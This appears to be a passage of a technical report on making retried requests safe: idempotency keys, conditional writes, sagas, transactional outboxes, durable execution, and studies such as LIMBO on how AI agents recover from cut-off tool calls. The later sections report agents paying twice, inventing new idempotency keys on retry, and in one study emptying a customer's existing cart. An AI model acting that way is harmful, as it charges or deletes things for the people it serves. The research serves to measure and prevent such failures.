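A sender that gets no reply therefore has to risk either a loss or a duplicate. Suppose a company asks its bank to pay 10,000 suppliers, each in a separate request, and the network loses 1 in 100 requests and 1 in 100 replies. If the company sends each request only once, about 100 never reach the bank, and those suppliers go unpaid. If it repeats each request until it gets a reply, every supplier gets paid, but about 100 get paid more than once because the reply to the first payment was lost.

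| Policy | What the sender does | How often the request takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| At most once | Sends the request and never repeats it | Zero times or once |
| At least once | Repeats the request until a reply arrives | Once or more |
| At least once, with repeats ignored | Repeats the request until a reply arrives, and the receiver recognises repeats | Once |

Engineers who advertise "exactly once" usually mean the policy in the last row, under which a request may arrive several times but takes effect only once.

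TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, already discards duplicates. It numbers the bytes it sends, so the receiving program gets each byte once and in order. But this holds only within one connection between two running processes. A restarted program opens a new connection, and TCP does not link it to the old one.

Brooker argued in 2014 that a message queue handing out every task exactly once would not solve the problem either. If a worker takes a task from the queue, makes the payment and dies before recording it, somebody still has to decide whether to repeat the task. Brooker knew of no neat solution that covers all side effects and suspected that none exists. He wrote that the simplest remedy that works well in practice is to make the tasks idempotent.

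### What makes an operation idempotent

An operation f is idempotent if running it twice leaves the same state as running it once, so f(f(x)) = f(x) for every state x. Small differences in wording can determine whether an instruction is idempotent.

| Idempotent | Not idempotent |
|---|---|
| Set the balance to 100 | Add 100 to the balance |
| Delete record 7 | Delete the newest record |
| Mark invoice 1043 as paid | Reverse the "paid" mark on invoice 1043 |
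| Pay invoice 1043 unless it is already paid | Pay the supplier 500 dollars |

The instructions on the left specify a fixed result or a fixed target. "Delete the newest record" specifies neither, so repeating it deletes another record, the one that is now the newest.

The definition of idempotence concerns the state that the caller cares about, so other things may change with each run. A second request to delete record 7 may return "not found" instead of "deleted", and the server may add another line to its activity log, but the deletion is still idempotent.

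HTTP, the protocol of the web, classifies request methods by whether they are idempotent. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) lists GET (read), PUT (store at a given address) and DELETE among the idempotent methods. POST is not idempotent. Programs commonly use it to create something new, and payment requests are usually POSTs.

### When repeating an idempotent write does damage

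Suppose the invoice program sets the supplier's bank account on file to account 1, and the reply gets lost. A clerk then changes it to account 2. The program gets no reply, so it repeats its request and changes the record back to account 1. The next payment then goes to the old account.

Setting x to 1 is idempotent, but the definition covers only repeats with no other operation in between. Suppose f sets x to 1, g then sets x to 2, and f is retried. The correct final state is g(f(x)), which is 2, but the retry produces f(g(f(x))), which is 1.

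Lee, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*, use a similar example to show that idempotence isn't enough when several clients share data. They want a stronger property, linearizability, which requires every operation to appear to happen instantly and exactly once, at some moment between its start and its completion. The example isn't linearizable because the program's write appears to happen twice, once before the clerk's and once after.

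A conditional write protects the clerk's change. The database stores a version number with each record and increments it whenever the record changes. A writer states which version it expects, and the database rejects the write if the current version is different.

| Event | Request | x afterwards | Version afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0 | 7 |
| The program writes, and the reply gets lost | Set x to 1 if the version is 7 | 1 | 8 |
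| The clerk writes | Set x to 2 if the version is 8 | 2 | 9 |
| The program retries | Set x to 1 if the version is 7 | 2 (rejected) | 9 |

The check has to use a version number, not the old value. If the request had been "set x to 1 if x is 0" and the clerk had changed x back to 0, the retry would have passed the check and overwritten the clerk's decision.

A conditional write keeps the data safe, but a program whose retry is rejected can't tell whether its first attempt succeeded. The version could have moved from 7 to 8 because the first request went through, or because the clerk moved it and the first request never arrived. Lee and colleagues mention a remedy for databases that leave clients unsure whether a transaction committed. The client adds an extra object with a unique identifier to its transaction and looks for that object after a crash. If the object is there, the transaction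 committed.

### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key builds that identifier into the request itself, so that the receiver can recognise a repeat and return the first result. For the 500-dollar invoice, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The invoice program creates a key, for instance a long random number.
2. It saves the key, the exact contents of the request and the time in its own database, and waits until they are durable.
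3. It sends the payment request with the key.
4. The payment service looks up the key. If the key is new, the service marks it as in progress and starts on the payment.
5. The service saves the payment, the key and its reply in a single transaction, then sends the reply.
6. If the same request arrives again, the service sends the saved reply and does not pay again.
7. The program records the reply and marks the invoice as paid.

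After a hard kill, the restarted program looks for saved requests without a recorded reply and resends each one unchanged, with its old key. If the kill came before step 3, the service receives the request for the first time and pays. If it came later, the service matches the key to the earlier request. The program does not need to determine which case applies.

The rule works only if the program saves the key before the first attempt. If the key exists only in the program's memory, a kill destroys it, the restarted program generates a new one, and the service treats the request as a second payment. Stripe therefore tells developers to save the key whenever a retry may come from a restarted process. The program also needs to save the request's exact contents, because a regenerated request might differ from the original, for example by containing a new timestamp.

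Step 5 has to be one transaction for the same reason the ledger could not be trusted after a kill. If the service paid first and saved the key afterwards, a crash in between would leave a payment without a key, and the retry would pay again. If it first saved the key as finished and then crashed before paying, it would answer the retry with a success even though no payment had been made.

The service can use a single transaction when the payment only changes its own database. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* treats this as the easier case. If the service has to call a card network to move the money, it becomes the caller in the same kind of exchange and needs its own saved key for that call.

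Suppose a bug makes a program reuse the key from a 500-dollar payment for a 700-dollar one. If the service returned the old reply, the program would wrongly treat the 700-dollar payment as made. The service can prevent this by comparing the new request with the original, or with a short fingerprint computed from it, and returning an error if they differ. Stripe has done this since 2015, according to its *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters now throw an error* (2015). Before then, it rejected a reused key only if the second request went to a different part of its interface.

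A retry can arrive while the service is still working on the original request. The service has no reply to return yet, and starting again would risk a second payment. The mark from step 4 lets it refuse the retry with a "conflict" error. The program should then wait and try again with the same key. Stripe warns that switching to a new key at this point can start a second operation.

Services keep idempotency keys for a limited time. *Idempotent requests*, from the subscription billing company Chargebee, gives a window of 30 minutes. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and has a 30-day window in version 2.

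A late retry is dangerous because the service no longer recognises it. Suppose an operator kills the invoice program on Friday evening and somebody restarts it on Monday morning. In version 1, Stripe may have deleted the key by then. It would then treat the retry as a new request, and the supplier could get paid twice. Stripe tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one, and to reconcile instead, which means comparing the program's own log with the service's records to find out which requests took effect. The program uses the time recorded in step 2 to determine when it must switch from retrying to reconciling.

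### Stripe's saved errors

According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of the API saves the first reply for each key once execution has begun, whether that reply is a success or an error. If the payment went through but the reply was lost, the program can repeat the request with the same key and receive the saved reply. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes this case, in which the customer pays only once.

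Saved errors are less helpful. After a server error, every retry with the same key returns the same error for as long as Stripe keeps the key. Retrying is safe but doesn't reveal whether the money moved. Retrying with a new key might return a useful reply or create a second payment, so Stripe tells developers to find out what happened to the original request first, by looking up the payment or reading Stripe's notifications about account events. That search is easier if the program attached its own identifier, such as the invoice number, to the payment in the original request.

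Stripe tries to repair failed operations after an incident, but it doesn't update the saved reply. An operation can therefore eventually succeed while repeated requests with the same key still return an error.

Version 1 doesn't save a reply if the request fails before execution begins, for instance because the program sent too many requests at once, so the program can try again with the same key.

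In version 2, by contrast, a retry doesn't repeat successful work, but Stripe tries to finish work that failed or stopped partway, then returns an up-to-date reply. This seems better for a program that may die and restart, because the same recovery rule can also finish an interrupted job.

### A standard that isn't finished

Jena and colleagues' document is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It would have every service take the key from the same place, a request header called Idempotency-Key. The current version, 08, is dated October 2026 and expires in April 2027 unless renewed.

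The draft assigns error code 400 to a missing key, 422 to a key reused with different request contents, and 409 to a repeat that arrives while the original request is in progress. It doesn't set a minimum lifetime for keys, but services that delete them must publish their deletion policy.

The new version marks its change to the rule for ordinary retries as still under discussion. In the previous version, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* by Jena and Dalal (2025), servers were to return the result of the completed operation, "success or an error", much as version 1 of Stripe's interface does. Under the new wording, the reply should be consistent with the request having been completed as the user intended. That also seems to fit version 2 of Stripe's interface, in which a retry can turn a failure into a success.

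The Idempotency-Key line doesn't yet protect requests to every server. According to the draft, a client can't rely on a server to honour the key unless its support is known in advance. A server that ignores the line will pay twice if a payment request is repeated. The draft lists nine organisations and projects that use the name Idempotency-Key, including Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay, and ten others that do something similar in another way. For example, PayPal calls its line PayPal-Request-Id, and Square puts the key in the body of the request.

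Keys that are easy to guess are also a security risk, because an attacker can send another customer's key and receive the reply saved for that customer. The draft recommends random keys and advises servers to combine each key with other information about the client before looking it up.

### RIFL and the cost of remembering

Saving a record of every request could slow down a fast system. Lee and colleagues measured this overhead with RIFL (Reusable Infrastructure for Linearizability), which they built into RAMCloud, a storage system that keeps all its data in memory.

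In RIFL, each client gets a unique number and numbers its own requests, and the two numbers together identify a request. When a server completes a write, it atomically appends to its log the new value and a completion record containing the identifier and the reply. If the data later moves to another server, the completion record moves with it, so the server that handles a retry has the record.

When a request arrives, the server checks its identifier and finds one of four states.

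| State | Meaning | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| New | The identifier has not appeared before | Executes the request |
| Completed | The request has already finished | Returns the saved reply |
| In progress | An earlier copy is still running | Drops the repeat or reports that work is under way |
| Stale | The client has already confirmed receiving the reply | Returns an error |

The "stale" state catches copies of a request that the network delivers very late, so a late copy of "set x to 1" can't overwrite a newer value.

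RIFL deletes a completion record once the client has received the reply, rather than after a fixed time. Each request includes the lowest request number for which the client still lacks a reply, and the server deletes that client's records below this number. To handle clients that disappear, RIFL gives each client a 30-minute lease, which the client renews at the halfway point. The server deletes a client's remaining records only after the lease expires, and it rejects any further requests under that lease.

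This makes a late retry safer than it is with keys that expire. If a client is cut off for two hours and then repeats a request, the server returns an error instead of executing the request again. The error doesn't show whether the first attempt took effect.

RIFL raised the median time for a durable write from 13.5 to 14.0 microseconds, less than 4 percent, and had no measurable effect on throughput. With a million simulated clients instead of one, the median rose only to 14.6 microseconds. Once RIFL existed, protecting each operation took just 17 changed lines of code, plus some shared code.

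These figures come from a small cluster with a very fast network, where servers could add the completion record to a log they were already writing. A service that needs a separate disk write for each key would add more latency. But the experiment shows that remembering requests need not be slow, and half a microsecond is negligible next to the time a payment request takes to cross the internet.

### Only the application knows what counts as a repeat

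RIFL's guarantee lapses if the client crashes and loses its state, which is what a hard kill causes. The restarted client gets a new number, so the server treats a repeat of its last request as new. Lee and colleagues accept this because a crash could leave some operations unfinished anyway. For the invoice program, this could result in a second payment.

Better networking software can't fix this by itself. TCP, a message queue or RIFL can recognise a copy of a message that it sent earlier, but if a restarted program composes a new request to pay invoice 1043, they all treat it as new, even if the wording is identical. They can't discard all identical messages, because a company may owe the same supplier 500 dollars on two invoices. The application has to give each operation an identity that survives a crash. Stripe's client libraries can generate keys and retry automatically while the program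 is running, but retries that span a restart need a key from the application.

The mistakes a key prevents depend on what it identifies. With a random key for each job, a retry is safe, but if two clerks enter the same invoice, the program creates two keys and pays twice. A key derived from the invoice number prevents that, and a restarted program can recompute it even if the original was lost. But if the company pays the invoice in two instalments of 250 dollars, the service treats the second request as a repeat of the first and returns the old reply, so the supplier never gets the second half. The key would also have to include the instalment number.

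After a failure, an AI agent's language model may write the request again, and Li observed agents that changed the idempotency key when they retried. The software that runs the agent can avoid this by creating and storing the key itself.

Many requests start with a person, who has no saved key. If a customer's browser crashes just after she orders something, she doesn't know whether the order went through. Lee and colleagues conclude that the system has to let her find out, for example by showing her order history, so that she can decide whether to order again. This works best if the system records either the whole order or none of it. If it recorded only two of her five items, she might not notice that three were missing.

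## Compensation and durable execution for work with many steps

An idempotency key makes a single request safe to repeat. But many tasks need several requests to different companies, and a kill partway through can leave some requests completed and others unsent. Suppose a travel agency's program books a flight, a hotel and a hire car for one customer. A transaction could make the three bookings atomic if they shared a database, but each company keeps its own, and none will lock a seat or a room while the agency's program finishes.

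### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, addressed a milder version of this problem inside a single database, where long transactions held data and delayed shorter ones. They proposed writing a long transaction as a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions run to amend the partial result. Programmers later adopted the idea for tasks that span several services.

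In the trip example, each booking is a step, and the programmer writes a compensation for each one, such as cancelling the flight. If a step fails, the program can recover backward by compensating for the completed steps, usually starting with the latest. It can also recover forward by retrying the failed step and continuing. Forward recovery works if the car company's website was down for a minute, but not if the company has no cars left. If cars are likely to sell out, the program should book the car first, so that there is nothing to cancel if that booking fails.

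### Two kills in one saga

To survive a kill, the program keeps a durable log of the saga and writes an entry before and after each request.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Booking the flight |
| 2 | Flight booked, number F12 |
| 3 | Booking the hotel |
| 4 | Hotel booked, number H77 |
| | *An operator kills the program, and it restarts* |
| 5 | Booking the car |
| 6 | No cars available |
| 7 | Cancelling hotel booking H77 |
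| | *An operator kills the program again, and it restarts* |

After the first kill, the program reads in the log that the customer has a flight and a hotel, so it moves on to the car. No cars are left, so it starts cancelling the earlier bookings.

After the second kill, the log doesn't show whether the hotel received the cancellation, so the program has to send it again. "Cancel booking H77" is idempotent, so repeating it does no harm. If the compensation were "refund 300 dollars", the customer could get 600, unless the request carried an idempotency key. Programmers therefore have to make compensations safe to repeat, like the steps themselves. Once the hotel confirms, the program cancels the flight.

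A compensation also has to succeed eventually. ARIES can always undo a change to its own pages, but an airline can refuse to cancel a ticket. The program then has to keep trying or hand the problem to a person.

If the first kill had come right after entry 3, the program wouldn't have known whether there was a hotel booking to cancel. It could have repeated the booking request with its saved key, received the booking number, and cancelled that booking. Trofimov and Novikov (*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, 2026) point out that compensation requires knowing which changes took effect. They examined recorded runs in which an AI agent's code had failed partway through. In three of them, the agent's recovery emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the run.

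### What a compensation can't restore

Compensation cannot always undo a step completely, because other people can see each booking as soon as the program makes it and may act on it before the saga ends. *Compensating Actions, Part of a Complete Breakfast with Sagas*, published by Temporal, which sells software for running multi-step tasks, overstates the effect when it describes compensation as undoing changes as if "it never happened".

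Suppose the agency's program books the hotel's last room, and the hotel turns another guest away. When the program cancels an hour later, the room is free again, but the guest has booked elsewhere. The airline may charge a cancellation fee. If the agency has already emailed a confirmation, it can only send a correction.

The customer may also act in the meantime. Sookocheff's *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* describes a user who sees the booking fail, tries again and books every part of the trip twice. The agency could prevent this by giving the trip an identifier before the first attempt and attaching it to every retry.

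### The transactional outbox

The agency also has to keep its own systems consistent. When the customer pays, the program marks the trip as paid in its database and sends a message to the invoicing system. As with the supplier's emailed receipt, if the program is killed between these steps, only the first will have happened, regardless of their order.

A transactional outbox is a table of outgoing messages in the program's own database. The program stores each message in the same transaction that changes the data, so after a crash the database contains both the message and the change, or neither. Another program, called a relay, reads the table and sends the messages. The invoice program's note about a pending receipt was a simple outbox.

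arc42's *Transactional outbox* describes an order service that marks an order as paid and adds an "OrderPaid" message to the outbox. If the service crashes right after committing, the message stays in the table and is sent after the restart.

The relay can crash too. Richardson's *Pattern* explains that the relay may send a message, crash before recording that it did, and send the message again after restarting, so the receiver has to recognise repeats. The outbox also doesn't update the two systems at the same moment. Morling's *Revisiting the outbox pattern* describes the result as eventual consistency, so for a while the database may show a payment that hasn't reached invoicing.

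### Running the program again from the top

With a hand-written saga log, the programmer has to work out from the entries where to resume. This is manageable for three bookings in a row but laborious for a program with loops, branches and parallel steps. Durable execution systems, such as Temporal and Microsoft's Azure Durable Functions, do it automatically.

The programmer divides the work into two kinds of code. Coordinating code, which Temporal calls a workflow, decides what to do next. Activities do the work that touches the outside world, such as booking a hotel. Burckhardt, Kallas and colleagues (2021), in *Serverless Workflows with Durable Functions and Netherite*, explain that Durable Functions doesn't save the program's variables or its position in the code. It saves a history of events instead. For the trip, the history might look like this when an operator kills the worker, the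 machine running the program:

| Event | Recorded data |
|---|---|
| Trip started | Customer and dates |
| Flight scheduled | Request to the airline |
| Flight completed | F12 |
| Hotel scheduled | Request to the hotel |
| Hotel completed | H77 |
| Car scheduled | Request to the car company |

Recovery then runs as follows:

1. Another worker loads the history and starts the coordinating code from its first line.
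2. The code asks for a flight. The history already contains the result, so the system returns F12 without contacting the airline.
3. The code asks for a hotel and gets H77 in the same way.
4. The code asks for a car. The history has no result for this request, so the system runs the activity.
5. The system appends the result to the history, and the program continues normally.

By step 4, the program's variables have the same values they had on the dead worker. The same method lets a program wait a week for a customer's approval without staying in memory. Durable functions in Amazon's cloud service also use this method. According to AWS's *Determinism during replay*, they run from the top on every invocation and return saved results for completed steps.

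### Why the coordinating code must be deterministic

Replay works only if the coordinating code makes the same choices every time it runs. In an example from Vanlightly (2025), a shop charges a customer's card at a discount if a promotion is still running, and at full price otherwise. The program charges the discounted price just before the promotion ends, and then crashes. When the program runs again, the promotion is over, so the program takes the full-price branch. The history has no result for a full-price charge, so the program charges the card again and the customer pays twice.

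In another of his examples, the program changes the data it bases its decision on. A customer has enough loyalty points to pay for an order, and the program deducts them. Sending the receipt then fails, and the program starts over. It looks up her points again, finds too few, and charges her credit card.

Making the clock reading or the customer lookup a recorded step solves the problem in both cases, because a replay then gets the original result. Durable execution libraries provide recorded versions of the clock, random numbers and unique identifiers. An idempotency key generated this way stays the same after a crash, which meets the requirement to save the key before the first attempt.

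Vanlightly notes that Temporal would stop with an error in some of his examples, because it checks that a replay matches the history. Durable Functions includes a tool that checks C# code for common mistakes of this kind. Burckhardt and colleagues also warn against very long histories, which developers can avoid by splitting a workflow or restarting it.

Updating the code during a run can also cause errors. Van Dongen, in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, describes a fraud-checking tool whose scores ran from 0 to 10 until an update changed the range to 0 to 100. An AI agent that got a score of 10 before the update and resumed after it would treat a highly suspicious payment as safe. She recommends finishing each run on the version of the code that started it. She was writing for Restate, which sells a durable execution system with this feature.

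### When a step finishes without a record

In the trip example, the car company may have accepted the booking just before the kill. The history would still contain only "car scheduled", so the system would run the activity again, and the customer could end up with two cars. Burckhardt and colleagues conclude that a workflow system can't in general guarantee that each step runs exactly once.

An idempotency key prevents a second booking only if the repeated request is the same as the original. Suppose a single activity looks up the cheapest hotel and books it. On the first run, it books hotel A and dies before the system records the result. By the second run, hotel B is cheaper, so the activity books that, and the customer has two rooms. The programmer can avoid this by making the search and the booking separate activities. The system then records the choice of hotel A before the booking starts,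 and a rerun can only try to book hotel A again.

*Fault-tolerant and Transactional Stateful Serverless Workflows (extended version)* (Zhang, Cardoza and colleagues, 2020) describes Beldi, a system that removes the gap for data it controls. Beldi supports small cloud functions that keep their data in a database. It gives each run of a function an identifier and numbers the operations within the run. When a function writes a value, Beldi stores the run identifier and operation number in the same database row, in the same atomic update. A rerun finds the entry and skips the write. ARIES keeps an LSN inside each page for the same reason.

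A separate collector periodically restarts functions that haven't finished. This is safe even if the original is still running slowly, because neither copy can repeat a write that the other has logged.

When one function calls another, the called function could finish, delete its records and then fail to return its result. The caller would call it again, and the work would run twice. To prevent this, Beldi requires the called function to get its result into the caller's log before it marks itself as finished. This works only if both functions use Beldi. For calls to anything else, such as an airline's booking system, Beldi guarantees only that the call happens at least once.

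### What the recording costs

Zhang and colleagues tested Beldi on Amazon's cloud with a travel reservation system, a social media site and a movie review service. At full load, Beldi made the median request take 2.4 to 3.3 times as long, and the slowest one percent of requests took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long. At low load, the median request took less than twice as long.

Most of the overhead of durable execution comes from waiting for storage after each step. Burckhardt and colleagues built Netherite, a new engine for Durable Functions that waits less often. It saves steps from many workflows in one write, much like group commit. It can also speculate, starting the next step before the previous one is in durable storage. They compared it with the existing engine on the same machines.

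| Workflow | Netherite's effect on the median completion time |
|---|---|
| A sequence of short tasks | 38 times faster |
| A transfer between two bank accounts | 4.3 times faster |
| Recognising objects in a picture | 17 percent improvement |
| Copying a database and disguising its contents, 20 to 25 minutes | No appreciable difference |

Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns both engines. Even so, the pattern is plausible, since recording takes up most of the time when the steps are trivial and hardly any when they are long. AI agents spend seconds or minutes on many of their steps, so recording probably takes up little of their time.

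Speculation has a drawback for work with external effects. After a crash, Netherite discards every unrecorded step, along with everything inside the system that depended on it, and runs those steps again. Burckhardt and colleagues call this guarantee causally consistent commit. It keeps the system's own data correct, but it doesn't cancel a hotel booking made in a discarded step. A crash could therefore repeat several outside requests instead of one, and the reruns may make different choices. Speculation is optional in Netherite, and a program that moves money seems better off without it.

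### Language models as recorded steps

A language model's output is partly random, so an AI agent's coordinating code in a durable execution system treats each call to the model as an activity and records the output. After a crash, the replay reads the recorded output from the history instead of calling the model again.

Suppose the model decides to book hotel A for 300 dollars, and a tool then makes the booking. The effect of a kill depends on when it comes:

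- If the system hasn't recorded the model's decision yet, the next worker calls the model again and may get a different hotel. This costs some money but does no other harm, because nobody has acted on the lost decision.
- If the system has recorded the decision but the tool hasn't started, the next worker books hotel A for 300 dollars, as the model decided.
- If the tool was running, the next worker sends the same booking request again, and the hotel has to recognise the repeat.

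This protection depends on recording the model call and the tool call separately. If a developer wraps the agent's whole turn in one activity and the process is killed partway through, the retry calls the model again for a new decision, even though the tool may already have acted.

*AgentRewind* (2026) uses such records to return an agent to an earlier point in its work. It writes one record for each model or tool call, including the full request and response. When the agent goes back, the software reads the results of earlier calls from these records, so their side effects don't happen again, and makes a new model call only at the chosen point. It can restore only the files it tracks.

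### Whether saving an agent's state is enough

By early 2026, several popular frameworks for building agents could save their progress and resume. *Checkpoints Are Not Durable Execution* (Schneider, February 2026) compared three of them with Dapr Workflows, a durable execution system. Schneider co-founded Diagrid, which sells products based on Dapr.

| Software | What it saves | What happens after a crash |
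|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The agent's state after each round of steps | Somebody has to notice and resume the run by its identifier |
| CrewAI, with flow persistence | The state after each completed method | Somebody has to reload the state, and the developer's code has to skip finished work |
| Google ADK | Every event, including tool results | Somebody has to resume the run, and finished tool calls return their saved results |
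| Dapr Workflows | The result of each activity | The system restarts the run by itself |

Five days later, Schneider's *Still Not Durable* made the same complaint about Microsoft's Agent Framework and Amazon's Strands Agents. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, sees it differently. Its *Durable execution* states that anyone who uses LangGraph with a checkpointer, which saves its state, already has durable execution.

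Part of the disagreement is about how much gets saved. Van Dongen describes a tool that calls an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after the email, a framework that saves only between tools runs all three again. This is a fair criticism of the default behaviour, but LangChain tells developers to wrap each operation in a separate "task", and LangGraph reuses the task's saved result after a restart. Developers also have to choose the right saving mode. In "sync" mode, LangGraph saves each checkpoint before continuing. In "async" mode, a crash can lose the latest checkpoint. "Exit" mode saves nothing until the run stops, so it offers no protection against a hard kill.

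Schneider's stronger point is that a library can't restart the process it runs in. He adds that LangGraph does nothing to stop two machines from resuming the same run at once. Restate and Diagrid both sell software that handles this and can run existing agent frameworks on top of it. Restate says its software works with tools including Pydantic AI, Google ADK and LangChain, while Diagrid's runs LangGraph's checkpointing on Dapr Workflows. ZenML has the opposite commercial interest. Its *No journal replay* argues that saving step results without replay or determinism rules suits long, unpredictable agent runs better, and promotes a product that works that way.

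Saving only the conversation at the end of each turn isn't durable execution, because a kill in the middle of a turn leaves no record of the tools that have already run. LangGraph in "sync" mode, with every outside action in its own task, comes much closer. Another machine can continue from its records, but somebody has to start that machine. Whether durable execution must include automatic restart is partly a matter of definition, and automatic restart isn't always an advantage, since an operator may have killed the agent on purpose.

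The vendors' examples tend to overlook the step that was running when the process crashed. Schneider describes an order process that crashes after the stock check but before the payment finishes. On recovery, the stock check returns its saved result and the payment runs again. He presents this as a success because the stock check doesn't run twice. In *Durable Execution for Building Crashproof AI Agents*, DBOS, another vendor, promises "no duplicate refunds" when an agent resumes after a failure. Neither result is safe unless the payment service recognises the repeated request.

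## What agents do when a tool call is cut off

An ordinary program can make a retry safe by resending a saved copy of its request. After an interruption, an AI agent's language model usually writes a new request instead, based on the conversation so far, including any error message. The new request may differ in its details, and it often has a new identifier.

Suppose an agent pays a 500-dollar invoice, number 1043, with the idempotency key "invoice-1043" and gets no reply. If the model uses "invoice-1043-retry1" in its second attempt, the service finds no earlier payment under that key and charges another 500 dollars.

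In *ACRFence* (2026), Zheng, Yang and colleagues found that restoring an agent from a checkpoint led it to repeat a completed payment in all ten trials. Mohammadi, Klein, Arora and Bindschaedler studied crashes around a tool call in a 2026 preprint, *When to Cross the Rubicon*. According to Trofimov and Novikov's summary of the preprint, agents made up a new key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

### LIMBO's twelve faults

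Li, who works at Microsoft, built a simulated business called LIMBO to measure how often agents duplicate a request and what prevents it. Its six services are social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In a typical task, the agent charges two or three customers for an invoice and emails the finance department. The instructions end by asking the agent to perform every action exactly once.

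LIMBO injects one of twelve faults at a chosen request. Four are plain failures, such as an outage, where the error message makes clear that nothing happened. The other eight leave the outcome unclear or hide a problem. A hidden ledger records what actually happened, and a charge made twice counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later.

Li ran 25,930 episodes (single attempts at a task) with nine models from five companies. Six were frontier models, among the most capable available in September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Two were weaker. Li reports the ninth, GPT-4.1, separately because its runs were incomplete.

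| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Duplicates, frontier models | Duplicates, weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the service returned an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in flight and took effect 90 seconds after sending | Timeout | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

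After a timeout, the frontier models nearly always checked whether the first request had taken effect before sending another. If only the reply is missing, the agent finds the payment and moves on, but if the request is still in flight, the agent finds nothing and pays again.

With double delivery, the agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to look anything up. Eight of the nine models had duplicate rates of 74 or 75 percent in this case. The remaining quarter were presumably requests that the service could safely receive twice.

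The choice of model made a much larger difference when a lookup could show what had happened than when it couldn't. On requests still in flight, frontier models still ranged from 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. In one run that Li describes, Astra asked a human operator what had happened instead of publishing an announcement a second time.

These rates may understate how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use, because the test instructions ended with a reminder to do everything exactly once, and few people add one. When Li removed the reminder for six models, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent for faults that a lookup can resolve, mostly because of the weaker models, and from 58 to 71 percent for requests still in flight.

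The choice of agent program had little effect on how often models duplicated requests. When Li ran some of the models in GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI, they duplicated requests in 27 to 30 percent of episodes, compared with 26 percent in a minimal program. But software that silently repeated failed requests cut the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once from 72 to 50 percent, because it created duplicates before the model had seen any error.

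### Looking too early

Waiting before the lookup should help with a request that is still in flight, but the agents in LIMBO didn't wait long enough. In 123 episodes an agent waited at least a minute before sending the request again, and all 123 ended in a duplicate.

Nearly all of these involved a service whose records lag behind events. LIMBO's email service, for example, warns that a sent message can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. If an email goes out 90 seconds after the agent's request, it may not appear there until 210 seconds after the request. The agents waited two minutes from the timeout, but the email had not gone out when the timeout occurred, so they checked the folder before the 210 seconds were up, found nothing, and sent the email again.

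Agents duplicated fewer requests on a social media platform that offered no way to look up past posts. Frontier models duplicated 13 percent of requests there, compared with 28 percent where they could check up-to-date records and 31 percent where the records lagged. With no lookup available, they asked the human operator in 87 percent of episodes. Where they could look up records, an empty result apparently made them too confident that the original request had not gone through.

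The operator in LIMBO is unusually helpful, though. He answers after 15 simulated minutes, when a request delayed by 90 seconds has already taken effect, and he can see exactly what happened. A real employee might see only the same incomplete list of posts as the agent.

### Why checking can't be enough

Li proves that better checking alone can't solve the problem. When a payment request with no key times out, the network may have lost it, in which case it will never take effect, or it may still be in flight and take effect a time δ after the timeout. A completed payment takes a further time λ to appear in the bank's records. Suppose an agent follows a policy that always gets the invoice paid within a time T of the timeout if the network has lost the request.

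1. If the network has lost the request, only a second request can pay the invoice, so the policy must send one within T.
2. If the request is still in flight, the bank's records show no trace of it until δ + λ after the timeout.
3. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent therefore sees exactly the same things in both cases up to time T.
4. The policy depends only on what the agent sees, so it sends the second request in both cases.
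5. If the original was still in flight, it takes effect too, and the agent has paid twice.

For example, if the agent always pays within ten minutes and the records lag by two minutes, an original call that takes effect 13 minutes after the timeout results in a double payment. Waiting longer can prevent this, but a long enough delay will still cause a double payment.

The result doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee that the invoice will get paid, for instance by stopping and reporting that it doesn't know whether the payment went through. It also doesn't apply if the agent knows the longest time a request can stay in flight, because the agent can then wait that long, plus λ for the records to catch up, and check once. Li writes that few services publish such a limit.

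He also tested how well waiting works. Software held back the agent's second request for a set time after the original, then looked up the original and let the second request through only if it found nothing. Half of the test used the fixed delay of 90 seconds, and the other half used unpredictable delays between 40 seconds and two hours.

| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, unpredictable delay | Average time per task, unpredictable delay |
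|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every request, no waiting | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Waiting after a timeout works better than using idempotency keys if the delay is short and known. If the delay is unpredictable, even an hour's wait leaves more duplicates than keys do, and most tasks can't wait an hour at every timeout.

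### A key on every request

Li's second proof shows that idempotency keys are enough to make a request take effect exactly once. It assumes that the service carries out at most one request per key, answers repeats with the original result, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent resends its request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one copy takes effect. No more than one does, because every copy carries the same key, including any that arrive late or that the network delivers twice.

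The argument fails if the service deletes the key before the last copy arrives, or if the agent loses or replaces the key.

In the standard version of LIMBO, only billing and one social media platform accept keys. Li added an optional key to every request that could do damage if repeated, and tested four models. The agents attached keys in 98 percent of episodes, and the duplicate rate across all faults fell from 28 to 4 percent. It fell from 61 to 9 percent for requests still in flight, and from 74 to 7 percent for double delivery.

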